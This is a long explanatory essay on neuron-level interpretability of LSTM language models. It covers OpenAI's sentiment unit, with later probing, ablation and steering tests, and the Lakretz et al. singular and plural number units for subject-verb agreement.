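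The trained probe confirmed this. OpenAI reports that it "used surprisingly few of the learned units", and when Radford and colleagues compared the units' contributions, one stood out. They published the trained network with *Code for Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, so anyone could repeat the search. A month later, Chada trained an L1 probe on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and plotted all 4,096 weights in a personal blog post, *Sentiment Neuron*. The weight at position 2388 was far larger than the rest. Wolfram's port calls the same unit 2389 because it counts from one instead of zero. A few other units had noticeable weights, but Chada could see no clear pattern in the ones he followed through the text.

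### What one number predicted

The main benchmark was the binary version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. A probe on all 4,096 units classified 91.8% of sentences correctly, compared with 90.2% for the previous best, an ensemble of 30 models. The probe matched an established convolutional network with 11 labelled sentences and the ensemble with 232. Both of those had used all 6,920 labelled training sentences.

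Radford and colleagues tried the same approach on seven other classification tests. The table shows its accuracy in percent next to the best competing result they list.

| Test | Probe on all 4,096 units | Best competing result |
|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences, positive or negative (MR) | 86.9 | 83.1 |
| Product review sentences, positive or negative (CR) | 91.4 | 86.3 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, binary | 91.8 | 90.2 |
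| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, finer scale | 52.9 | 53.6 |
| Subjective or objective sentences (SUBJ) | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Opinion polarity (MPQA) | 88.5 | 93.3 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 92.88 | 94.09 |
| Full business reviews (Yelp) | 95.22 | 95.64 |

The model's clear wins all came on tasks that sort single sentences from reviews into two classes. One of these wins should count for somewhat less, since Radford and colleagues say that the product reviews almost certainly overlap with their training text. They were puzzled that the model beat the record on the binary Treebank task but not on the finer scale. The model may be better at telling positive from negative than at judging how strong the sentiment is, which would explain the result, but they did not test this.

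Radford and colleagues tested the single unit on IMDB reviews. They fitted one threshold to its value at the end of each review and counted higher values as positive. This was 92.30% accurate, slightly better than the 91.87% of a strong supervised system based on words and short phrases. Using all 4,096 units raised accuracy to 92.88%, or about six more correct reviews per thousand.

They concluded from this small gain that one unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the model retained. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) later disputed this claim in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. The comparison shows that the other units add little once the probe has the sentiment unit, but not how well they would do without it. Even if a second group of units carried a full copy of the same information, adding that group would not raise the score.

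A histogram of the unit's final values on the IMDB reviews had two clearly separated peaks, one mostly of negative reviews and the other mostly of positive ones, even though training used no sentiment labels. This is a stronger result than a good threshold score, because a threshold can also do well when the values form a single broad peak with positive reviews towards one side. The task has only two labels, though, so the histogram gives little information about the unit's value after a lukewarm review.

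In the version of the paper submitted to ICLR 2018, Radford and colleagues trained a second network that differed only in how they parameterised the weights. Its best single unit, which they picked on separate validation data, scored 92.42% on IMDB. This makes it less likely that the unit in the first network was an accident, although two networks are a small sample and both learned from the same reviews.

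### Character by character through a review

Radford and colleagues coloured the text of six IMDB reviews by the unit's value after each character, with red for negative and green for positive. They picked the six at random from 100 high-contrast reviews, so the examples are clearer than typical reviews. The unit's value acted as a running estimate of sentiment that rose and fell with the tone of the passage. Strong words such as "best" and "horrendous" shifted it sharply.

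The unit's value also changed at text that carries no sentiment. In OpenAI's example, "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value dropped after "lost" and dropped further at the end of the sentence, even though "in the film" is neutral. Chada saw the same thing in Yelp reviews, where the largest changes typically came just after a full stop. A unit that only detected emotional words would have stopped changing after "lost". The later drop suggests that the network delays part of the update until the sentence is complete and can no longer continue with something like "but I loved it anyway". This explanation fits the plots, but nobody tested it, for instance by moving the full stop.

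Chada's examples also show the unit's value matching a review's overall sentiment despite words or phrases of the opposite sentiment. It stayed positive through "expensive" and "disappoint" in one positive review, and negative through a compliment about the town's pie in one negative review. The unit failed on other reviews. One opened with sarcasm and closed by recommending a different restaurant, and the unit responded to both as praise. Another was plainly negative, but the value stayed positive throughout, and Chada could not find a reason.

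To get a score on the whole Yelp set, Chada used only the sign of the unit's value. This gave about 93.67%, almost the same as the 93.66% that Radford and colleagues report for a conventional word-count classifier trained on Yelp's own labels. Chada describes this as prediction without any labelled data. The sign rule itself uses no labels, but the choice of that unit from the 4,096 depended on labelled reviews.

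### Yelp, long reviews and sea turtles

Radford and colleagues used the Yelp set, which at 598,000 reviews was far larger than any of the other test sets, to see how much extra labels would improve the probe. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled reviews, then rose by only a little over one percentage point as the number of labels grew ten-thousandfold. The final accuracy of 95.22% was slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used the 500,000 most frequent words and phrases.

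Such a plateau is expected if a single unit carries most of the sentiment information. A probe with one useful input has only a weight and a threshold to learn, and ten examples can largely determine both. More labels help only if the other units contain information that the first one lacks. On Yelp they contain a little, as Chada's probe on the full layer reached 94.86%, about 1.2 points above the result from using only the sign of the single unit.

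Radford and colleagues offered several reasons for the ceiling. A linear probe on fixed values eventually stops improving, while a model trained for the task can keep adapting. Yelp reviews discuss hospitality, location and atmosphere, which hardly matter in product reviews. They also suspected that a byte-level model concentrates on the last few sentences of a long document.

Leakage makes the last reason plausible, since even a forget gate of 0.999 would keep only 37% of a stored value after 1,000 characters. Because the probe uses only the final state, a review that opens with three paragraphs of complaint and ends on a polite note could be classified as positive. Chada's results are evidence against this, at least for the single unit. He plotted the lengths of the reviews that it classified correctly and incorrectly, and the two distributions looked the same. But a misleading ending is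 a different problem from length, since many long reviews repeat their verdict in the closing lines, and a short memory does no harm there.

A wider network did better on long texts. OpenAI's follow-up, *Block Sparse GPU Kernels*, repeated the set-up with LSTMs in which most connections were missing. A network with about the same number of weights but many more units reduced the IMDB error to 5.01%, from 7.12% for the original full layer. These figures are for whole layers, so they don't show whether one unit still accounted for most of the performance.

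The model was weak on text other than reviews. On SICK, a test of how closely two sentences are related in meaning, its scores had a correlation of 0.792 with human ratings, against 0.858 for the older method trained on books. SICK's sentences come from descriptions of images and videos, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". On a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, the model was 75.0% accurate, between the 73.0% of the book-trained method and the 77.4% of a system built from machine-translation metrics. The model had learned what reviews required, and opinions are more central to reviews than the kinds of scenes SICK describes.

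### Writing reviews with the unit held fixed

An intervention experiment set this work apart from Karpathy's. A language model can write text by sampling a character from its predictions, taking that character as the next input and repeating. Radford and colleagues generated text this way while setting the sentiment unit's hidden state at every step to +1 for one set of samples and −1 for the other. All other units ran as usual.

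The forced value can affect the text through the layer that predicts the next character and through the gates of every unit at the next step. In the prediction layer, a constant value makes the same letters slightly more likely and others less likely at every position. That can't produce "happy" in one place and "waste of money" in another without also misspelling other words. Most of the effect on sentiment therefore has to come through the other units, which respond to both the forced value and the sentence so far.

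The paper includes five random samples for each setting. With the unit set to +1, the model generated text about trousers with matching seams, a spare cord for the kitchen and the "Best hammock ever!" One of these five samples, about a newsletter, wanders and is positive mainly in the words "Great stuff". With the unit set to −1, the model generated text about a blank package, earphones that did not fit and a broken product.

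The negative samples are more mixed in sentiment than the positive ones. Three of the five contain praise, such as "Great little item" before a complaint about fitting it to a crib. Radford and colleagues found that every negative sample had at least one negative sentence, but some also had positive ones. They suggest that the training data may be responsible, because it contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

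That imbalance also affects how much the samples prove. The researchers did not measure a success rate, for example by having people or a separate classifier label a few hundred samples, and they printed no samples from the untouched model for comparison. A rough calculation can stand in for that baseline. If the untouched model wrote five positive reviews for every negative one, five positive samples in a row would turn up by chance 40% of the time, so the positive set is weak evidence that the unit controls sentiment. Five negative samples in a row would turn up about once in 7,800 attempts. Even allowing for the mixed samples, the negative set is hard to explain unless the unit influences what the model writes.

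Chada repeated the experiment informally. He set the unit to positive and gave the model the opening words "I can't", which usually lead to a complaint, and the model continued with "wait to try the other flavors". He also reported samples that did not match the chosen sentiment, again without a count. When he fixed a different unit, number 801, at −1, the model produced an enthusiastic film review, and he suspected that this unit was also related to sentiment. This is weak evidence, because it is a single sample from a model that favours positive reviews.

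The values +1 and −1 may also lie far outside the unit's normal range. Wolfram's port colours text by the same unit's hidden state on a scale from −0.1 to 0.1, which suggests that ordinary reviews seldom bring it near 1. If so, the samples were generated with a signal perhaps ten times stronger than usual, and a value from the normal range might have steered the text much less.

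## Later tests of the sentiment unit

The other 4,095 units added little to the sentiment unit, so Radford and colleagues inferred that this one unit held almost all the sentiment information. Donnelly and Roegiest, of the Toronto company Kira Systems, also removed the unit to test how well the others did without it.

Researchers ran four sets of reviews through OpenAI's released network, recorded the final cell states and trained logistic probes on three inputs. The table gives each probe's accuracy in percent.

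| Test set | All 4,096 units | Without the sentiment unit | Sentiment unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Film review sentences (MR) | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Product review sentences (CR) | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Without the unit, accuracy fell by about half a point on three of the sets and rose slightly on the Treebank. Donnelly and Roegiest took the rise as a sign that the unit can hinder a classifier, but it amounts to only two more correct answers out of 1,821 (1,673 instead of 1,671), far too few to support that conclusion.

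The same caution applies to their next experiment, in which they deleted each of the 4,096 units in turn. The best resulting accuracy was 92.15%, or seven more correct sentences than with all units. The deleted unit, used alone, was barely better than guessing. The best of 4,096 attempts will usually look like an improvement by luck alone. Deleting several such units together brought no substantial gain, as expected if the effect was mostly luck.

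Some of the full-layer scores differ from the original ones. On IMDB, for example, Donnelly and Roegiest got 92.28%, while Radford and colleagues got 92.88%. Donnelly and Roegiest describe shuffling each dataset and splitting it again into 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, so their probes were trained and tested on different texts from the original ones. With this split, the IMDB test set would have 10,000 of the 50,000 labelled reviews, and sampling alone typically shifts a score on that many by about 0.3 points. The probe's settings may account for some of the remaining difference. On the Treebank, the score matches the original after rounding. All their Treebank scores correspond to whole numbers of sentences out of 1,821, the size of the standard test set, so they probably kept the standard split there.

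The unit comes closer to "almost all" on some texts than on others. On IMDB, which Radford and colleagues used for their claim, the unit alone scores 0.8 points below the full layer. On the three sets of single sentences it scores about three points below, and on the Treebank adding the other units removes more than a quarter of its errors. But guessing would score about 50%, and the unit alone provides 92% of the full layer's improvement over guessing on the Treebank and 98% on IMDB. Donnelly and Roegiest therefore overstate their case when they write that it does not contain "all or most of the knowledge needed for sentiment detection".

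### Sufficient but not necessary

An input is sufficient for a task if a classifier can do the task with that input alone, and necessary if the classifier fails without it. An input can be sufficient but not necessary when other inputs carry the same information.

Suppose a network estimates a review's sentiment as e, which is +1 for favourable and −1 for unfavourable. Let t stand for something unrelated, such as whether the review is of a film (+1) or a household product (−1). Unit A holds e, unit B holds 0.2e + t, and unit C holds 0.2e − t.

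| e | t | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | B + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

B and C mostly follow the type of product, and a threshold on either unit alone classifies at most three of the four rows correctly. Adding the two units cancels t and recovers e exactly.

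Suppose that e is right about 92 of 100 reviews and that unit A fails to match it on three of those 92. A probe on A alone classifies 89 reviews correctly, while a probe on B and C, or on all three units, classifies 92 correctly. A is nearly sufficient, but deleting it does not reduce accuracy. The real Treebank scores follow the same pattern.

An L1 probe, the kind used to find the sentiment unit, would put little weight on B and C, because together they need five times as much weight as A to produce the same effect.

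### A hundred random units against one

In the real network, such combinations are easy to find. Donnelly and Roegiest drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, trained a probe on each set and tested it on the Treebank. Most of the sets beat the sentiment unit's score of 88.52%, which fell in the lower tail of a roughly bell-shaped distribution. If the draws came from all 4,096 units, only about 24 of the sets would have included the sentiment unit, too few to explain the result. The layer is large enough for 40 non-overlapping sets of this size, which suggests that many separate groups of its units carry information about sentiment.

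This result is good evidence that the network also stores sentiment outside the unit. It is weaker evidence against the unit's importance, because a probe on the unit has one weight to fit and a probe on a random set has a hundred. It also takes about a hundred ordinary units to match this one, which shows how unusual it is.

Donnelly and Roegiest reached a similar figure by removing units from highest to lowest weight in the full probe. Accuracy matched the sentiment unit's when about 100 units remained, then dropped steeply. Unlike the result from random sets, the interpretation of this one depends on whether "highest" ignores the sign of the weight, which they do not specify. If it does not ignore the sign, the last hundred units were those with the strongest negative weights, which would be among the most useful in the layer.

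Comparing the sentiment unit with other single units is fairer. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a separate probe on each of the 4,096 units and found that many predicted sentiment poorly, but that some rivalled the sentiment unit. They show this in a plot but don't give the number of rival units or their scores. If those scores are close to the sentiment unit's, they weaken the original account more than the random sets do, because an L1 probe can make one member of a small group of similar units look unique. Unit 801, which Chada suspected of affecting the sentiment of generated text, might belong to such a group.

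### Deleting an input and switching off a unit

In all these experiments, the sentiment unit stayed active in the language model. Donnelly and Roegiest removed its final value from the probe's input after the network had processed the whole text. The unit's hidden state had fed into the gates of every other unit at every character, so some of the sentiment information in those units may have come from the sentiment unit.

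The deletion therefore shows that a probe does not need the unit, but not whether the language model does. An investigator could test this by holding the unit at zero, or at its average value, throughout each review and measuring how much worse the network predicts the next character. A new probe trained on the other units would then show whether they can represent sentiment independently. Accuracy near 91.87% would indicate that they can, while a sharp fall would indicate that they had depended on the sentiment unit. Neither Radford and colleagues nor Donnelly and Roegiest reported such a test. The samples generated with the unit held at +1 or −1 suggest that a strong forced value influences the output, but they don't show how much the network depends on the unit in ordinary text.

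*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* describes a later test of this kind on a transformer. The researchers found a direction (a fixed weighted combination of units) that tracked sentiment, and removed it at every position while the model processed Treebank sentences. The model's own accuracy at classifying the sentences, with no probe trained on labels, fell from 100% to 62%, against 50% for guessing. The researchers also found that the model gathers sentiment at positions with no sentiment of their own, such as punctuation marks and names, which resembles the jumps Chada saw in the sentiment unit after full stops.

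### One word at the end

Donnelly and Roegiest also questioned using only the values after the last character. They added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test text in one run and "Terrible" in a second.

Adding "Wonderful" to the end of each sentence lowered the full-layer probe's accuracy on the Treebank from 91.76% to 52.17%. About half of the sentences are favourable, so a probe that always predicted "positive" would score close to this. "Terrible" lowered accuracy to 72.16%. On the product review sentences, "Terrible" lowered accuracy more than "Wonderful" did, to 48.01% compared with 77.06%.

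As an alternative, Donnelly and Roegiest averaged each unit's value over the whole text and trained a probe on the averages. Suppose a unit stays at −0.5 for 100 characters of complaint and then at 0.8 for the ten characters of a space and "Wonderful". Its final value is 0.8, but its average is (−50 + 8)/110, or −0.38, which still indicates a complaint. On the Treebank, the probe scored 89.13% with "Wonderful" added and 88.03% without it. They do not explain this small difference.

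Although the averages were more robust, the final values did better on unaltered sentences in all three sets of short texts. On IMDB, the averages did slightly better, at 92.82%, and a probe using both reached 93.86%. But on the Treebank, the combined probe was almost as vulnerable to added words as the probe on final values alone, scoring 53.93% with "Wonderful" added.

The probe on averages also gave large weights to more units than the probe on final values did. How much one unit stands out therefore depends partly on when the investigator records the activations.

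Reacting strongly to the latest word helps a network predict the next character, because praise is more likely to follow "Wonderful". It is a mistake to treat the network's state at that moment as a measure of the whole text's sentiment. The test also used all 4,096 final values, so it does not show how much of the change came from the sentiment unit.

The results on IMDB, where reviews are about ten times longer, suggest how the network weighs old and new text. Adding a single "Wonderful" only reduced accuracy to 91.16%, so the final state reflects more than the last word. Adding ten words reduced accuracy to 50.30%. Evidence evidently builds up over a long review, but a short run of recent words can still outweigh it. This fits Radford and colleagues' suspicion that their model concentrates on the end of a document.

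### The unit in newly trained networks

Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the network and again found one unit with a much larger weight than the rest. Its sign was reversed, so high values indicated an unfavourable review. They report the same reversal in a copy trained by NVIDIA.

The reversal is harmless because the sign of an LSTM unit is arbitrary. Flipping the sign of every weight that feeds a unit's candidate g flips the sign of its cell state and hidden state. If every weight applied to that hidden state also changes sign, the network's predictions stay exactly the same. The sign that training produces depends on the random starting weights.

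Anyone who steers a newly trained network has to check the sign of its sentiment unit. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019), which uses an implementation built on NVIDIA's, describes forcing the unit to +1 for favourable fake reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones. In a network with the opposite sign, the same settings would reverse the intended sentiment.

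NVIDIA's copy used the same design and Amazon reviews as the original. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) cut the training time from a month to four hours by spreading the work over 128 graphics processors. Their fully trained networks of 4,096 units scored between 90.1% and 91.2% on the Treebank, slightly below the original, and a network with 8,192 units reached 93.8%. These scores come from probes on the whole layer, and the paper does not discuss single units. However, the accompanying code, *Sentiment discovery*, includes a step that selects the most relevant units, one by default, and fits a second probe to them.

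*Concept neurons*, a student project by Carvalho at the University of Freiburg, mainly examined whether single neurons encode parts of speech such as noun and verb, but it also repeated the sentiment experiment. Carvalho trained an ordinary LSTM with 2,048 units, stopping after 22 days and about 65 million reviews. One unit again stood out, with the opposite sign to OpenAI's. It classified 80% of Treebank sentences correctly, compared with 84.8% for the full layer. It misclassified a sentence praising "old-fashioned swashbuckling" as negative. A dominant sentiment unit can therefore emerge without the multiplicative design, although this network was less accurate overall than OpenAI's.

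In *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis from the same department, Denk (2018) varied the amount of training text. No sentiment unit emerged with 0.2 million reviews, but a network of 2,048 units trained on 20 million had one. More text and more units both improved the results, while the length of the training window hardly mattered. The full-layer probe reached about 87%.

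The reproductions show that the unit still emerges when the hardware, network size and design change. Because all these networks learned from Amazon reviews, it remains unknown whether the unit would emerge from other kinds of text or in another language. *Lost in Activations* (Singh, De Clercq and Lefever, 2026) examines individual neurons for emotion detection across languages, but in multilingual transformers rather than in recurrent networks trained on reviews.

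### Spam, song lyrics and music

Denk also tried the method on spam and mood. For spam, she trained networks on 23,220 emails. Her own system gave lopsided results with a single unit, but in a preliminary run with other software, one unit reached 87% and all 1,024 units reached 91%. For mood, she trained networks on 57,650 song lyrics but found no unit that separated happy songs from sad ones.

The failure with lyrics is hard to interpret. In the preliminary run, the full layer was only 62% accurate and the best unit 61%, while an earlier classifier built for the task had reached 72.5%. The network had learned little about mood, so no unit could represent much about it. Denk also had fewer than 0.2 million songs, and 0.2 million reviews had been too few to produce a sentiment unit. More training text might have changed the outcome.

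*Learning to Generate Music With Sentiment* (2021), a more informative exception, trained a multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units on music and fitted an L1 probe to labels for positive and negative pieces. The probe used 161 units, and no single unit held most of the signal. An L1 penalty favours a single unit when one is enough, so this result suggests that the model spreads sentiment over many units.

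The researchers therefore could not control the music by setting one unit. Instead, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of numbers and keeps the most successful versions. It adjusted the weights of all 161 units and scored each version by whether the probe gave the generated pieces the intended label. Even the best version for negative music did not produce consistently negative pieces. The researchers suspected that positive pieces outnumbered negative ones in the training music, much as five-star reviews had outnumbered one-star reviews in the Amazon data.

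## Two units that carry singular and plural across a sentence

Grammatical number is easier to test than sentiment because each sentence contains the right answer. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural, even though the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) turned this rule into a test in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. The network processes the words before the verb, and the investigator compares the probabilities it gives to the singular and plural forms of the verb. In this example, the network is correct if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even if some other word scores above both.

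Choosing the number of a verb is easy in most sentences. Linzen and colleagues trained one network on only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, and it still chose the wrong number just 4.2% of the time. The hard cases contain an attractor, their term for a noun between subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's. A 50-unit network trained directly to predict the verb's number was wrong on 17.6% of sentences with four attractors. A language model of the same size did worse than chance on the hardest cases, and a published language model with 8,192 units in each of two layers was wrong on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. The researchers concluded that a network does not learn agreement from next-word prediction alone.

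*Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) reached a more favourable conclusion with a better-tuned language model. The model had two LSTM layers of 650 units each and was trained on about 80 million words of English Wikipedia. On Linzen's sentences, it was nearly as accurate as the network trained directly on verb number. To check that the model did not rely on meaning, such as the fact that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, the researchers replaced the content words of real sentences with random ones. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". Average accuracy in English fell from 81.0% to 74.1%, though the English test started from only 41 real sentences. *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (Kuncoro,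 Dyer and colleagues, 2018) also found that LSTMs learn long-range agreement if they have enough capacity.

These experiments measured the models' predictions. Lakretz and colleagues used Gulordava's English model unchanged and looked for the units that carry the subject's number (singular or plural) to the verb.

### Sentences built for the test

Natural sentences differ in many ways at once, so Lakretz and colleagues generated their own from small pools of words, including 20 nouns for subjects and objects, 15 verbs and 5 prepositions. They used seven sentence patterns, the simplest of which produced sentences like "the boy greets the guy". Three patterns added one or more adverbs before the verb. The other three put a phrase such as "near Pat" or "near the car" after the subject, and one of these also included an adverb.

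Each pattern had a singular and a plural version. When a common noun stood between the subject and the verb, its number also varied, giving four conditions: both nouns singular, both plural, and the two mismatched combinations. Each condition had 600 sentences. The researchers left out agreement across a relative clause, such as "the boy that the girls like greets", because the clause contains its own subject-verb agreement.

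### Removing 1,300 units one at a time

Donnelly and Roegiest had deleted the sentiment unit only from the input of a probe. Lakretz and colleagues fixed each of the 1,300 units at zero, one at a time, while the model itself processed the sentences, then measured its choice of verb. Two units in the second layer, 776 and 988, had far larger effects than any other.

The table gives accuracy in percent. A dash means that removing the unit cost less than 10 percentage points.

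| Sentence up to the verb | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
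| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| Linzen's natural sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural, and unit 988 only when it is singular, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural and singular units, or together the long-range number units. The losses are too large to be explained by chance, even after picking the worst two of 1,300 results. With 600 sentences per condition, sampling alone typically shifts a score near 50% by about two points.

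Without the plural unit, the model still chooses the plural verb in 78.3% of sentences when the noun before the verb is plural, but in only 48.0% when that noun is singular. The nearest noun thus strongly influences the verb, which suggests that other units also carry number and follow the nearest noun rather than the subject.

Even the intact model does slightly worse on "the boy near the cars" than on "the boys near the car". Lakretz and colleagues suggest that word frequency is responsible. The English plural form "greet" is also the infinitive and the form used with "I" and "you", so a model that falls back on frequency will lean towards it. Later results in Italian fit this explanation. The Italian plural verb has its own form, and singular subjects were easier.

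### A missing effect on natural sentences

On Linzen's natural sentences, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy by 18.6 points, while removing the singular unit lowered it by less than 10. Lakretz and colleagues point out that this set mixes many kinds of sentence, and they take the result as a reason to use constructed sentences.

A mixture can hide an effect if few of the sentences are hard, but about three quarters of the sentences in this set had at least one attractor. Gulordava and colleagues had drawn 2,000 sentences with no attractor, 2,000 with one and 2,000 with two, and then added all 1,676 available sentences with three or four, instead of taking a plain sample of Wikipedia.

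A rough calculation shows that mixing singular and plural subjects is not enough either. If removing unit 776 reduced accuracy on plural subjects to 50% and did not affect singular ones, about 42% of the subjects must have been plural to produce the overall loss of 18.6 points. Removing unit 988 caused an overall loss of under 10 points, so the other 58%, which were singular, lost less than about 17 points on average. If they had behaved like the constructed sentences, which lost 33 points when an attractor was present, their average loss would have been about 24 points. The singular unit therefore seems to matter less in natural text.

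Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, offer a likely reason. They studied the same model and many of the same constructed sentences with a method that splits every activation into a part due to a chosen source and a remainder. This let them predict the verb from the first part alone. One source was the constants in the gate formulas, which add the same amount at every word of any text.

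When only these constants counted, the model chose the singular verb for 98.8% of sentences like "the boy near the cars" and for all sentences like "the boys near the car". When Jumelet and colleagues instead kept only the subject's contribution and excluded everything involving the constants, accuracy was 60.5% for singular subjects and 100% for plural ones. The model thus defaults to a singular verb and needs evidence from a plural subject to choose a plural one. This default can still produce many correct singular verbs when the singular unit is removed, but it does not fully replace the unit, since the removal lowered accuracy to 54.2% on sentences like "the boy near the cars".

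The same work complicates the word-frequency explanation. In the training text, the plural forms of the test verbs occurred more than five times as often as the singular ones. The constants of the output layer favour the plural, as Lakretz and colleagues would expect, but the constants in the gates favour the singular. Jumelet and colleagues were surprised to find a default for the rarer form. This default is less surprising if the gates reflect the number of subjects rather than of verb forms, because 68% of the subjects in Linzen's Wikipedia sentences were singular. Nobody has tested that explanation on this model.

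None of this fully explains why the effect is missing. To explain it, we would need separate accuracy figures for natural sentences with singular and plural subjects, which Lakretz and colleagues do not give.

### "The boys near the car greet", gate by gate

The plural unit has to clear its old memory, store the number of "boys", keep that value unchanged at "car" and output it when the verb is due. Lakretz and colleagues worked out which gate values this would require, then plotted the actual values, averaged over all sentences in a condition, which closely matched the predicted ones.

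The numbers below are invented but follow the reported pattern. The unit represents a plural subject as a negative value. Its cell state after the opening "the" is 0.2, a value carried over from earlier text.

| Word taken in | f | i | g | o | Cell state C | Hidden state h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.90 | −0.893 | −0.641 |
| near | 0.98 | 0.30 | −0.60 | 0.10 | −1.055 | −0.078 |
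| the | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −1.032 | −0.077 |
| car | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.993 | −0.721 |

At "boys", the forget gate f is nearly closed, which erases almost all of the leftover 0.2. The input gate i is open, so the unit stores 0.95 × −0.95, or about −0.90. The output gate o is also open, which makes the stored value available if a verb follows.

At "near", the forget gate opens and keeps 98% of the stored value. The input gate has not closed completely, so a second, smaller write takes the cell state past −1. The real units' input gates were also partly open one word after the subject, which was their only departure from the ideal pattern. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the delay in closing helps with compounds such as "car doors", where the second noun determines the number. They also report cell states below −1 for the singular unit. A single write cannot take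 the cell state below −1, so the unit must either write more than once or keep something from before the subject.

The singular noun "car" tests whether the unit keeps the plural value it has stored. It produces a candidate g of 0.90, with the opposite sign to the stored value. Because the input gate is at 0.02, only 0.018 is added to the cell state, which stays at −0.993. If the gates had been set as they were at "boys", the cell state would have jumped to about 0.80, and the unit would have signalled the wrong number.

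Meanwhile, the singular unit's cell state stays much closer to zero after "boys", because its input gate opens widely only for singular subjects. This explains the one-sided results of the ablations. Fixing unit 988 at zero erases the stored number when the subject is singular, but changes little when the subject is plural, since the unit would have been near zero anyway.

### From a stored value to a verb form

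The output layer gives every word in the vocabulary a score, a weighted sum of the second layer's hidden states plus a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If one word's score is d higher than another's, its probability is e^d times as large.

Since the plural unit codes plural as a negative number, its weights to plural verbs must be negative and its weights to singular verbs positive. Suppose they are −2 for "greet" and +2 for "greets". After "car", the hidden state is −0.721, so the unit adds 1.442 to the score of "greet" and subtracts 1.442 from that of "greets". This shifts the difference between the scores by 2.88 in favour of "greet" and multiplies the odds of "greet" over "greets" by about 18.

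Now suppose the other units, influenced by "car", put "greets" one point ahead. With the plural unit working, "greet" still leads by 1.88 points and gets 87% of the two forms' combined probability. With the unit fixed at zero, "greet" gets only 27%, and the sentence counts as an error.

In the real model, the weights from each number unit to the test verbs formed separate groups for singular and plural forms, with the signs that the negative coding requires. Two arbitrarily chosen comparison units showed no such separation. This evidence is independent of the ablations and shows what the units' values mean. It also suggests why both units are in the second layer, which feeds directly into the output.

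### Ten units that follow the latest noun

Removing either number unit hardly affected performance on simple sentences, so other parts of the network must carry number over short distances. Lakretz and colleagues looked for these parts with a probe trained at one word and tested at others. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had earlier used probes to track number as a language model processed a sentence, and had improved the model's accuracy by intervening on its internal states.

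The researchers trained the probe to predict the subject's number from the network's activity at the subject. They then applied it, without retraining, to the activity at every later word of sentences in which the two nouns differed in number. If the probe still works several words later, the network still represents the number in the same form.

They measured the probe's success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it gives a higher plural score to a randomly chosen sentence with a plural subject than to one with a singular subject. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. At 0, the probe ranks every pair wrongly, so the activity still carries information about grammatical number, but with the sign reversed.

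A probe on either long-range unit alone stayed accurate all the way to the verb. A probe on all the other units worked well up to the second "the", but its AUC fell to about 0 at the second noun. If these units had only lost the subject's number, the AUC would have been near 0.5. An AUC near 0 means they had switched to the second noun's number, which in these sentences is always the opposite of the subject's.

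Lakretz and colleagues identified ten second-layer units that behave this way and also have separate output weights for singular and plural verbs. They call these short-range number units. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the simple sentences more than removing random sets of ten did (p < 0.01 against 1,000 such sets), though the paper doesn't give the size of the drop. The random sets control for the harm that removing any ten units might do.

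The short-range units may also cause the model's mistakes. The researchers noticed that the long-range units almost always held the right number even when the model chose the wrong verb, but they did not measure how often. The accuracy scores also fit this explanation. Adding "kindly" before the verb raised accuracy from 92.0% to 99.2% for "the boys near the car" and from 87.2% to 91.2% for "the boy near the cars", as expected if the influence of the latest noun weakens with distance.

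### The unit that sets the gates

The number units are unaffected by "car" only if something keeps their input gates closed between the subject and the verb. Lakretz and colleagues suspected that other units track the sentence's structure, and searched for them using a numerical measure of that structure.

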